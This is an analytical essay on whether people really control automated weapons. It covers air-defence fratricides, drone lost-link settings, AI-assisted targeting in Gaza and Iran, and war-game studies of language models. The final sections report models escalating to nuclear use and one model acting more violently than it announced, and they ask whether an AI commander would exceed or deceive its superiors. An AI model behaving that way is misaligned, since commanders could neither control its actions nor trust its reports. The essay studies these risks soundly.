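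One of the losses was a British Tornado. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. In response, commanders ordered Patriot launchers to stay on standby, so that the software could choose a target but not fire until people had checked the target again.

Then electromagnetic interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted the launchers prepared. Commanders had added standby as a human check, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker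 and found a US Navy F-18 instead.

The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days in which those nine missiles appeared, so the two losses amounted to about one in 20,000 flights. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, pointed out that they were two of only 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 percent. If real missiles are rare enough, a defence can be right about nearly every aircraft it sees and still be wrong about almost one in five of its targets. The example base could reduce this problem without changing its software by keeping its own aircraft away from the likely direction of attack.

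The Defense Science Board blamed three things. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF), which sends a coded query that the aircraft's transponders should answer, had performed very poorly, as it often had in exercises. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not share enough information. The crews also followed a largely automatic procedure that suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace full of friendly jets. The Board wanted operators to have more control.

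Hawley found that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but that the crews' training did not cover the problem. An Army board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". It also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them to do. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise traces the losses to the way the military buys and develops software.

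Better training would help, but Hawley doubted it would be enough. The general who asked him to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and slow to understand the situation when they suddenly have to step in. Hawley still supported automatic operation against a large missile attack, because operators who checked everything might be overwhelmed.

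### When the crew makes the mistake

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first said the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators found the plane was climbing and inside the corridor.

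The ship's computers had recorded this correctly, but crew members reported a descent and a military transponder code. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* pointed out that at least one other American ship had the same information and interpreted it correctly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Fogarty's report suggested that the crew, under stress from a simultaneous gun battle with Iranian boats, may have become fixated on the task and unknowingly distorted the data.

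The displays made the mistake easier to make because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Officers had to work it out from successive altitude figures on a smaller readout. Fogarty recommended better screens as well as better training.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Flight 655 as a case in which a crew rejected the system's correct identification of an airliner. The published findings support the narrower claim that the system had the right height and transponder code and the crew misread or misreported them. About seven minutes passed between take-off and the missile launch, compared with 80 seconds at the example base. The extra time did not prevent the mistake, because the officers were fighting another battle and expected an attack.

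A human decision also led to a more recent loss. On 22 December 2024, after a Houthi attack with drones and cruise missiles, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile. The jet's two airmen ejected before the interceptor hit it. The second interceptor passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

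The captain of USS Gettysburg decided to shoot, so a human was in the loop. Navy investigators found the decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), but he had poor information. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and its data link with other forces had failed repeatedly, and that the crew on duty did not know the IFF was broken. A Navy officer said the software problem behind the IFF failure affected other ships too.

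According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both interceptors within about a minute. A cease-fire order that takes five minutes might come in time during a slow drone raid, but at the example base every missile would have landed by then.

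The loss of three American F-15s over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 may have been a pilot's mistake rather than a failure of an automatic ground defence, so it is weaker evidence about such defences than it first appeared. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during an Iranian attack, and that all six crew members were safe. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* connected the incident with AI. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet. Swarajya's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Mistakenly Shot Down Three US F-15 Jets* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single pilot had fired three missiles.

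| Loss | Machine | People | Displays, links and procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Recorded the flight correctly | Reported a descent and a military code | Screens made a climb hard to see |
| Tornado, 2003 | Classified it as a missile | Trusted the classification | IFF did not identify the jet as friendly |
| F-18, 2003 | Tracked a missile that did not exist | Director forgot, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode | "Ready" also meant "fire" |
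| Super Hornet, 2024 | IFF and data link failed | Captain ordered the shot; nobody stopped it in time | Carrier and cruiser gave pilots conflicting information |
| Three F-15s, 2026 | No fault reported | A pilot reportedly fired | Not public |

People approved the shots in 1988 and 2024, so requiring approval would not have prevented those losses. It might have prevented the F-18 loss, where the director did not mean to fire. The table leaves out cases where supervision worked. When an operator stops a mistaken shot, there is no wreckage and often no investigation, so accident records tend to make people look worse at supervision than they are.

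### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can count how often people resist bad advice as well as how often they accept it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published by Horowitz and Kahn in 2024, used a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side, much like the officer with 8 seconds for each track. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

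In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier images, where a careful look was enough to spot wrong advice, the cadets followed the AI's advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the civilians.

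These rates understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the comparison apparently includes trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer, and a cadet who then kept a correct answer was not rejecting advice. Each cadet did five easier trials, and about four-ninths of those came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 trials. The comparison uses 516, close to that total.

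It is also uncertain whether military training explains the cadets' better results, since they may simply have tried harder. They got 77 percent of the practice images right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance. The gap in results remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but those scores are only a rough measure of effort.

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but it can make the rare error harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the example base's software could therefore make its duty officer less useful as a check.

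No participant in these experiments worked a night shift, and about half the advice they received was wrong, whereas a real crew might see one serious error in a year. Cadets also have less experience than serving operators. A 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko involved the US military, but it studied trust in AI, not performance at a console. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

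The Army's operational tests are probably better evidence about serving crews. Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when the testers departed from the script. By then the Army was teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but it still moved them to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

### Armed border posts

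People supervising an automatic gun on a border fence have more time than those supervising a missile defence, since a person on foot may need several minutes to cross the open ground in front of the gun. But the gun has to distinguish soldiers from farmers, refugees and people trying to surrender. The American exemption for base defences does not cover guns that choose people as targets.

In 2010 South Korea tested sentry guns made by Samsung Techwin on its border with North Korea. Their sensors could pick out a person, but accounts have long differed over whether the guns could fire without approval. The company said at the time that they could not.

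South Korean guards have not always reacted to automatic detection. In February 2021 a North Korean man swam around the eastern end of the border. South Korea's military found that cameras had recorded him ten times and that alarms had gone off, but that guards had missed or ignored him the first eight times. People who hear too many false alarms start to ignore real ones, which is the opposite of automation bias. An armed post that fired on every alarm would avoid this problem, but it would also fire at whatever set off the false alarms.

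Israel put remotely operated machine guns in towers along the Gaza fence. Soldiers in control rooms watched the cameras and could fire after a commander approved. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used drones to drop explosives on cameras, communications masts and guns. Attackers then broke through the fence in many places and overran the base at Nahal Oz, where many of the camera operators worked.

The guns failed because the attackers destroyed them, cut their links to the control room or reached the operators. Full autonomy would have helped only a gun that was still intact after losing contact. Such a gun might have killed some of the attackers, but it might also have fired on civilians or hostages near the fence. Armoured cables, a second control room farther away and troops close to the fence would have been safer remedies. Senior officers had also dismissed their own observers' warnings about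 Hamas's preparations, a failure that software on the guns could not have fixed.

### NATO's border plan and Golden Dome

NATO plans to automate much more of a border. In January 2026 Thomas Lowin, a German brigadier general at the alliance's land command, told Welt am Sonntag about a zone of sensors, drones and other robotic weapons along the borders with Russia and Belarus, which NATO hoped to finish by the end of 2027. He said people would always be responsible for the decision to use weapons, but that could mean approving every shot or only switching the zone on.

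The calculation for the base suggests that supervision will be hardest when many weapons arrive at once. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland over several hours, and allied pilots shot some of them down. At that pace an officer can approve each shot. Thirty cruise missiles arriving together would leave the officer with the choices in the table above, and an attacker could pick the sector of the long border with the fewest officers. NATO could publish how many targets each officer along the border would supervise and how long it would take to stop the automatic defence.

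Part of Golden Dome, the US missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would be even harder to supervise. The plan calls for interceptors in orbit that would hit long-range missiles during the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. A solid-fuelled missile burns for about three minutes. If, for illustration, sensors took 45 seconds to detect it and plot its course, and the interceptor needed 100 seconds to reach it, a person would have 35 seconds to decide. The president could hardly be briefed in that time, so a duty officer or the software would need advance authority to fire.

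Mistakenly firing at a rising rocket would be much less deadly than missing a nuclear warhead, but the rocket might be carrying astronauts or, during a crisis, a Russian satellite. Ground-based interceptors would have more time, since an intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour. The case for removing the human therefore applies to Golden Dome's first layer, but not necessarily to the others.

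### A test with real crews

A convincing test would have serving crews use the real software for full shifts against simulated raids of different sizes. The testers would randomly assign some crews to approve each shot, some to approve whole raids, and some to watch an automatic defence that they could halt. They would also run the same raids with no crew. In a few raids, the software would label a friendly jet as a missile with high confidence, or the IFF would fail without any warning on the screen.

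The testers would count the missiles that got through and the friendly aircraft that the defence hit, and time how long each crew took to notice a mistake and stop it. Supervision would be worth having if the crews hit fewer friendly aircraft than the software did alone, without letting through so many more missiles that more lives were lost than saved.

The difficulty is keeping the mistakes surprising. Crews that met a mislabelled jet every hour would start looking for one, so each crew could face perhaps two. The testers would need about 80 surprise mistakes per arrangement to distinguish one in which crews stop 60 percent of wrongful shots from one in which they stop 80 percent. Testing three arrangements would take some 120 crews. That would be expensive, but the Navy told reporters it had spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis software since the Gettysburg shootdown.

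If crews stopped few wrongful shots under any arrangement, calling the defence supervised would be misleading. Officers would have to use their judgment before the raid, when they choose the defence's mode, the kinds of target it may engage and the routes their own aircraft fly home.

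## Does human control hold once a strike force is sent out?

Officers usually have time to reconsider a strike, but only while a signal can reach the drones. If a jammer, a hill or a broken aerial cuts the link, the drones follow instructions loaded before take-off.

### What a drone can do when its link fails

A drone that loses contact can return, wait, finish the assigned attack or choose new targets. In each case, the base commander and the higher headquarters remain in command, because losing contact does not end their legal authority, but they lose control of the drone. The table shows what replaces that control.

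| Setting | What directs the drones | Can a recall arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A route home that staff loaded before take-off | The drones have already turned back |
| Wait | A holding pattern, with a rule for when the wait ends | Yes, if the link comes back in time |
| Finish the attack | The last targets that an officer approved | Only if the link comes back before impact |
| Choose new targets | Software, within the limits of the order | Only if the link comes back before the software attacks something |

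Returning is the safest setting for people near the target, but it lets the enemy defeat the whole force with a jammer. The drones may also lead the enemy to the base, whose own interceptors could mistake them for an attack. Waiting uses up fuel, so a small drone that circles for ten minutes may not be able to reach the target afterwards. A drone that finishes its attack keeps to the officer's choice, although the information behind that choice gets older every minute. A drone that looks for new targets makes a choice that no officer has examined. (Until 2023 the Pentagon's directive had a clause against this for semi-autonomous weapons.)

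Lost-link settings can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact during a test flight in Maryland. It did not turn back as programmed and strayed into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost contact with a Reaper drone over Afghanistan and sent a fighter to shoot it down before it left the country. Shooting down a drone is a kind of override that needs no radio link to it, but it would be hard to do against a dozen small drones 100 kilometres from the example base.

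### When headquarters cancels the strike

Suppose 12 drones leave the example base at 2:00 a.m. to attack lorries 120 kilometres away. They fly at 50 metres a second, so they should arrive at 2:40. The link fails at 2:15. At 2:20 the higher headquarters learns that a ceasefire will begin at 2:30 and cancels the strike. The order reaches the duty officer at 2:23.

If the drones are set to return, they will land at about 2:30 and the cancellation makes no difference. If they are set to wait ten minutes and then return, the duty officer has two minutes to recall them if the link is restored, but they will return anyway. If they are set to finish the mission, they will attack at 2:40, ten minutes into the ceasefire, unless the link is restored first. The risk is greater still if they are allowed to choose new targets. If the lorries have gone, the drones may keep searching until their fuel runs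 out or their order expires, and may hit a vehicle that headquarters does not know about.

The duty officer could send a faster drone after the strike drones to relay the recall. At 100 metres a second, a relay launched at 2:23 would come within 30 kilometres of them at 2:36. If its radio could reach that far, the recall would arrive four minutes before the attack. A relay launched two minutes later would not get within range until 2:40, the time of the attack, because each minute of delay in launching the relay delays the recall by two minutes. The relay might also run into the same jamming.

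Headquarters is in command throughout, and its cancellation binds the base commander as soon as it arrives. But the drones are still carrying out the earlier order, even though nobody has disobeyed the new one. Investigators would want to know who chose the lost-link setting and whether the officers tried every other way to reach the drones. The setting therefore belongs among the limits a commander writes before a mission.

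A commander choosing between finishing and returning has to guess how often headquarters will cancel a strike after contact is lost. If it cancels one in 100, a force set to finish will carry out one unwanted attack for every 99 wanted ones. Returning is better only if that one attack does more harm than missing the other 99. An attack that restarts a war might well do that much harm, but an attack on a radar in an empty desert probably would not. The commander could also change the setting from night to night, choosing "return" whenever ceasefire talks are under way.

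### Drones in Ukraine

Jamming has pushed drone makers in Ukraine to automate the end of the flight. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If a lorry ten kilometres from the pilot carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, the two signals are equally strong at the halfway point, but 500 metres from the lorry the jammer's signal is about 360 times stronger. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends, so pilots tend to lose contact just before impact.

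Tracking software can steer a drone into its target even if the link to the pilot fails. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software follows it in the camera picture. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres, which is 20 seconds of flight at 25 metres a second. A recall sent in that time may not arrive, but a person chose the target and saw it very recently.

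Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Software that has to find the target itself does much worse. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone maker named Matviyuk, who told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company the outlet interviewed said it did not leave the final strike to software, because the risk to bystanders was too high.

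Those companies are describing their own products and have a reason to sound careful. But the commercial argument supports their claims, since an army gains little from a drone that fails to recognise most of its targets. That could change as recognition software improves. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the drone has a shorter range and the cable can snag or break.

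Most small attack drones still need a pilot each. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one Ukrainian unit had used software from a company called Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. A planner, an operator and a navigator ran the three drones, a job that would otherwise have taken nine people. People chose the target, and the drones set the timing of their strikes among themselves. Swarmer had tested the software with as many as 25 drones. If one operator had to spend ten seconds checking each of 25 drones before it attacked, the last would wait more than four minutes, so human approval of each attack will be harder to keep as groups grow.

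The best-supported claim about Ukraine is that software often flies a drone the last stretch towards a target a person has picked. Credible accounts also describe small groups of drones that time their own attacks. The evidence that any drone there picks its own targets is weaker and comes largely from Ukrainian intelligence's description of the Russian V2U.

### Svod and Russian commanders

Russia's army has had trouble with control because its junior officers are used to carrying out detailed orders from above, and many lack the experience to change a plan when the enemy does something unexpected. Svod, its new battlefield software, is supposed to help. UNIAN's *Росія планує за допомогою ШІ поліпшити тактику на фронті*, a Ukrainian summary of a Forbes article, describes Svod as a program that combines intelligence, models how an operation might go and steers front-line commanders towards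 the best course of action. Commanders would see the results on computers or tablets they already use.

Trials ended in December 2025, according to the same summary. Battalions near Pokrovsk were to receive Svod first, from April 2026, and it was to be in use throughout the forces by September. In late November RIA Novosti's *В зоне СВО испытали цифровую систему взаимодействия и осведомленности* (2026) relayed a defence ministry statement that all six Russian groupings in Ukraine had tested it. Khomyakov (2026) writes in *Russia's Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption* that the next stage will add users and services at different levels of command. The rollout may be behind schedule, since testing Svod in every grouping is much less than giving every battalion a tablet.

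Forbes expected Svod to allow some tactical flexibility while keeping control centralised, as quoted in Lenta.ru's *В США заговорили о российской ИИ-системе для управления боевыми действиями* (2026). CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes Svod as part of a move from one all-embracing command system towards software for particular tactical jobs. Bondar considers it less centralised than the systems Western countries have tried to build, according to Project Ploughshares.

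Because Svod lets officers of different ranks see the same information, a major may redirect a drone without asking, but a general may also start giving orders about single drones. These accounts infer Svod's effect from its design and from official statements, and they do not measure whether Russian officers now decide faster or better. Forbes also doubted that Svod could predict an enemy that changes its methods as often as Ukraine does. None of these accounts describes Svod as choosing or firing at targets by itself.

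### Approval before launch

If a recall may not get through, the decision before launch matters more. An officer can approve a target after looking at recent pictures, considering who else is nearby and asking why the staff believe it is military, or can simply confirm that an item on a list has the right label and pass it on. Both would count as having a human in the loop, but only an officer who examines the target is likely to notice that the list is wrong.

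The best-known account of officers approving software-generated targets with little review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. The officers said that early in the war Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army reportedly approved its use after a sample check found it was right about 90 percent of the time. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

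The army denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either version against the army's records.

If the officers were right, the human check could have caught very few mistakes. An error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 wrong names, and checking only whether each belonged to a man would remove only the women. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. The Israeli military has kept using AI, and Mother Jones reports that it detected hundreds of thousands of targets this way between October 2023 and the end of 2025, though that figure doesn't measure how closely anyone checked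 them.

### The Iran war

American forces used AI on a large scale when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The main program was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

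The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, declared under oath that AI had helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic. The figures average out to about one target every three minutes, but officers could have had longer to look at each. Forty teams working in parallel round the clock could have spent almost two hours on each target, and staff may have prepared many of the strikes beforehand. The total therefore does not show whether officers reviewed the targets carefully or approved them hastily.

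AI could make review more careful. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts to process it. Software that processed all of it could show an approving officer a warning that no one would otherwise have read. But review becomes less careful if commanders use the time they save to approve more targets.

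### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American air strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. These figures come from *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

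A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The missiles were Tomahawks, recent versions of which can receive new instructions by satellite in flight. A recall might have reached them, but only if someone had first realised that the target was a school.

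The Pentagon has not released its findings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined in March to say whether AI had played a part, citing the pending investigation. Public knowledge of the inquiry comes from unnamed officials, who told Bloomberg that investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* retells their account in more detail. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the military's main target database still listed it as a military facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The old label went into Maven, which helped combine the intelligence and rank the targets. Intelligence staff, imagery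 specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and confidence in the label stayed high throughout. The available accounts do not show that an AI decided to attack the school.

Some personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Even if the software worked as designed, officers would have over-relied on it if they counted on it for a check it was not built to make.

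Having several reviewers helps much less when they all start from the same record. Five people who each had an independent, even chance of noticing the mistake would all miss it about once in 32 times, but if they all trusted the database, they would miss it nearly every time. Semafor points out that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the label unless someone compared old and new pictures. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm might have made that comparison, but the Pentagon had reportedly cut it from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the site.

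*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. The earlier strikes are a good reason not to treat such mistakes as a product of AI, but they don't rule out that software made this one more likely. According to officials, more than 1,000 potential targets had to be assessed and approved within days, and without Maven the staff might have had to choose fewer.

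Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it, The New Indian Express reports. Targeting experts have also suggested automatically comparing target data with public sources such as Google Maps and having a person review any discrepancy, according to NDTV. That would give reviewers a source independent of the military database. If the software flagged 5 percent of 1,000 targets, officers would have 50 to examine closely, which seems feasible even in a hurried week.

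### Records that would show how officers approve targets

An army could show how its officers approve targets by publishing how long they spent on each one, what share they rejected and how many attacks they aborted after approval. The time should include only the minutes when an officer had the evidence open, because a file can sit on a screen for an hour while the officer does something else.

The rejection rate is most useful when somebody also knows how often the software is wrong:

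*wrong targets approved ≥ wrong targets proposed − targets rejected*

If 3,700 of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list were wrong and officers had rejected 370 names, at least 3,330 wrong names would have remained. A low rejection rate alone doesn't show that human review is failing, since the proposals may have been good. To test the reviewers, an army could add known errors to the list during exercises, such as a school still labelled as a military site, and count how many they catch.

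An aborted attack is evidence that someone kept watching after approval and could still control the weapon. The Israeli army has released videos of strikes that it called off when civilians appeared. The videos show that crews can abort a strike, but not how often they do, because the army chooses which videos to release.

The best-known figure for time per decision, 20 seconds in Gaza, comes from anonymous officers, and the army's account contradicts it. For the Iran war, Lebanon24's *تقرير أميركي*, a summary of an article in The Atlantic, says that the US military mostly released the number of targets struck, 13,000 in the first weeks, and the equipment used. The Pentagon refused repeated requests for more, citing operational security. Those totals don't show how long officers looked at a target, how many targets they rejected or how many attacks they stopped.

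Central Command's report on Minab was still unpublished in late November, according to the same summary. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also includes a provision meant to force its release. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days would not start until the inquiry was finished, and the Pentagon still described it as ongoing, although officials told Bloomberg that it had been all but complete for months. Both provisions, as The Straits Times describes them, concern reports on civilian harm, which could explain how one bad target got through but not how many others the reviewers stopped.

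## Would an AI commander keep to its orders?

Officers who can't check every decision or be sure of reaching the drones have to rely on the AI director to follow their orders. For example, the base commander orders it to stop the launcher lorries before dawn with at most 12 drones. If it counts fuel lorries as launchers, it has misread the order. If it understands the order but chooses a route so long that the drones run out of fuel, it has planned badly. If it understands the order and plans well, but sends a 13th drone because one lorry is left, it has exceeded its authority.

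Clearer wording may prevent the misreading, and better software may prevent the bad plan. The extra drone is harder to prevent, because rewording a limit will not stop an AI that understood the limit and ignored it. Most published tests measure planning or crisis judgment, and few check whether an AI obeys a superior's orders.

### The war games of 2024

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models, the software behind chatbots, run imaginary countries. According to a policy brief on their work by Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2024), each simulation had eight "nation agents", all based on the same model. That model was GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 or Llama 2. Over 14 turns the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from sending a message to launching a nuclear strike. The simulations began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack, and the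 researchers ran each scenario ten times per model.

Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes. GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, produced the most extreme results. The agents played governments with no superior, so the games tested their judgment but not whether they would obey orders.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with people. They gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams drawn from 214 national security experts, then to the models. Players first recommended rules of engagement and later a strategy for responding. Presidential orders set the priorities, and the researchers also ran the models without those orders. This came closer to testing how a model handles instructions, although the players only made recommendations and had no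 forces to misuse.

The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices also depended on whether the researchers asked for a decision directly or first had the model write out a discussion among the players. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. An army therefore could not assume that describing an AI commander as a cautious officer would make it act cautiously. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are mainly useful for deciding what to test in newer ones.

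### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

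The models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw the options described in words, without numbers ranking them by violence. The side that took the more violent action generally gained territory, and gained more if its action was much more violent. A lead of five points ended the game. Nine games had no stated deadline and could last 40 turns, while the other 12 had a deadline. Each nuclear-level action also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps.

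At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of their choices.

Of the three all-out nuclear attacks, only one was a model's deliberate choice. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Its choices were still extreme, but counting only outcomes would wrongly suggest that it chose all-out war twice.

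GPT-5.2 won more often and escalated further under a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out war, rose from 175 to 900. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of time and story. Even so, the result is relevant to the written order for the drones in the valley, which expired at 4 a.m. An AI director that is restrained at 2 a.m. might take more risks at 3:55 with two lorries left, and a test without a deadline would not reveal this.

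### How far a game predicts conduct in command

Payne's rules rewarded aggression, because a side that backed down lost ground if its rival did not. The models also received the result of every turn. Payne concludes that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, but his scoring largely guaranteed this. The games can show that a model learned which moves won, but they are weaker evidence that it would escalate after its commander had told it not to.

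The models were also playing characters. Payne's briefing described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so a model that made a violent move could simply have been following its assigned character. Payne replies that models given the same profiles behaved very differently, and that their habits persisted when they changed sides. This is good evidence that the choice of model affected behavior, but it doesn't show how the models would behave in another role, such as a subordinate's.

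Once Claude was taking nuclear-level actions in the games, it usually did something more violent than it had announced. It was deceiving an enemy, as human commanders also do, and the games never tested whether it would deceive its own headquarters. Still, the results are a reason to check what an AI director does instead of relying on its reports. Payne's *Shall we play a game*, from King's College London, reports that the models wrote some 760,000 words of reasoning, or more than 1,100 for each decision. Testers can compare such a record with the actions that followed, although a model's stated reason may not be what drove its choice.

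Having people play Payne's game too would have helped show whether the models or the game's rules led to the nuclear strikes. If military officers had also used nuclear weapons in 19 games out of 20, the rules would probably be the reason. If the officers had used them in only two, the models would look much more dangerous. People take risks in games that they would avoid in a war, so it is fairer to compare the models with people playing the same game than with the real history of the Cold War.

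No published replication of Payne's games appears to exist. The nearest later test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which put single questions to eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country making the decision and some of the wording. They asked each question five times, with the possible answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

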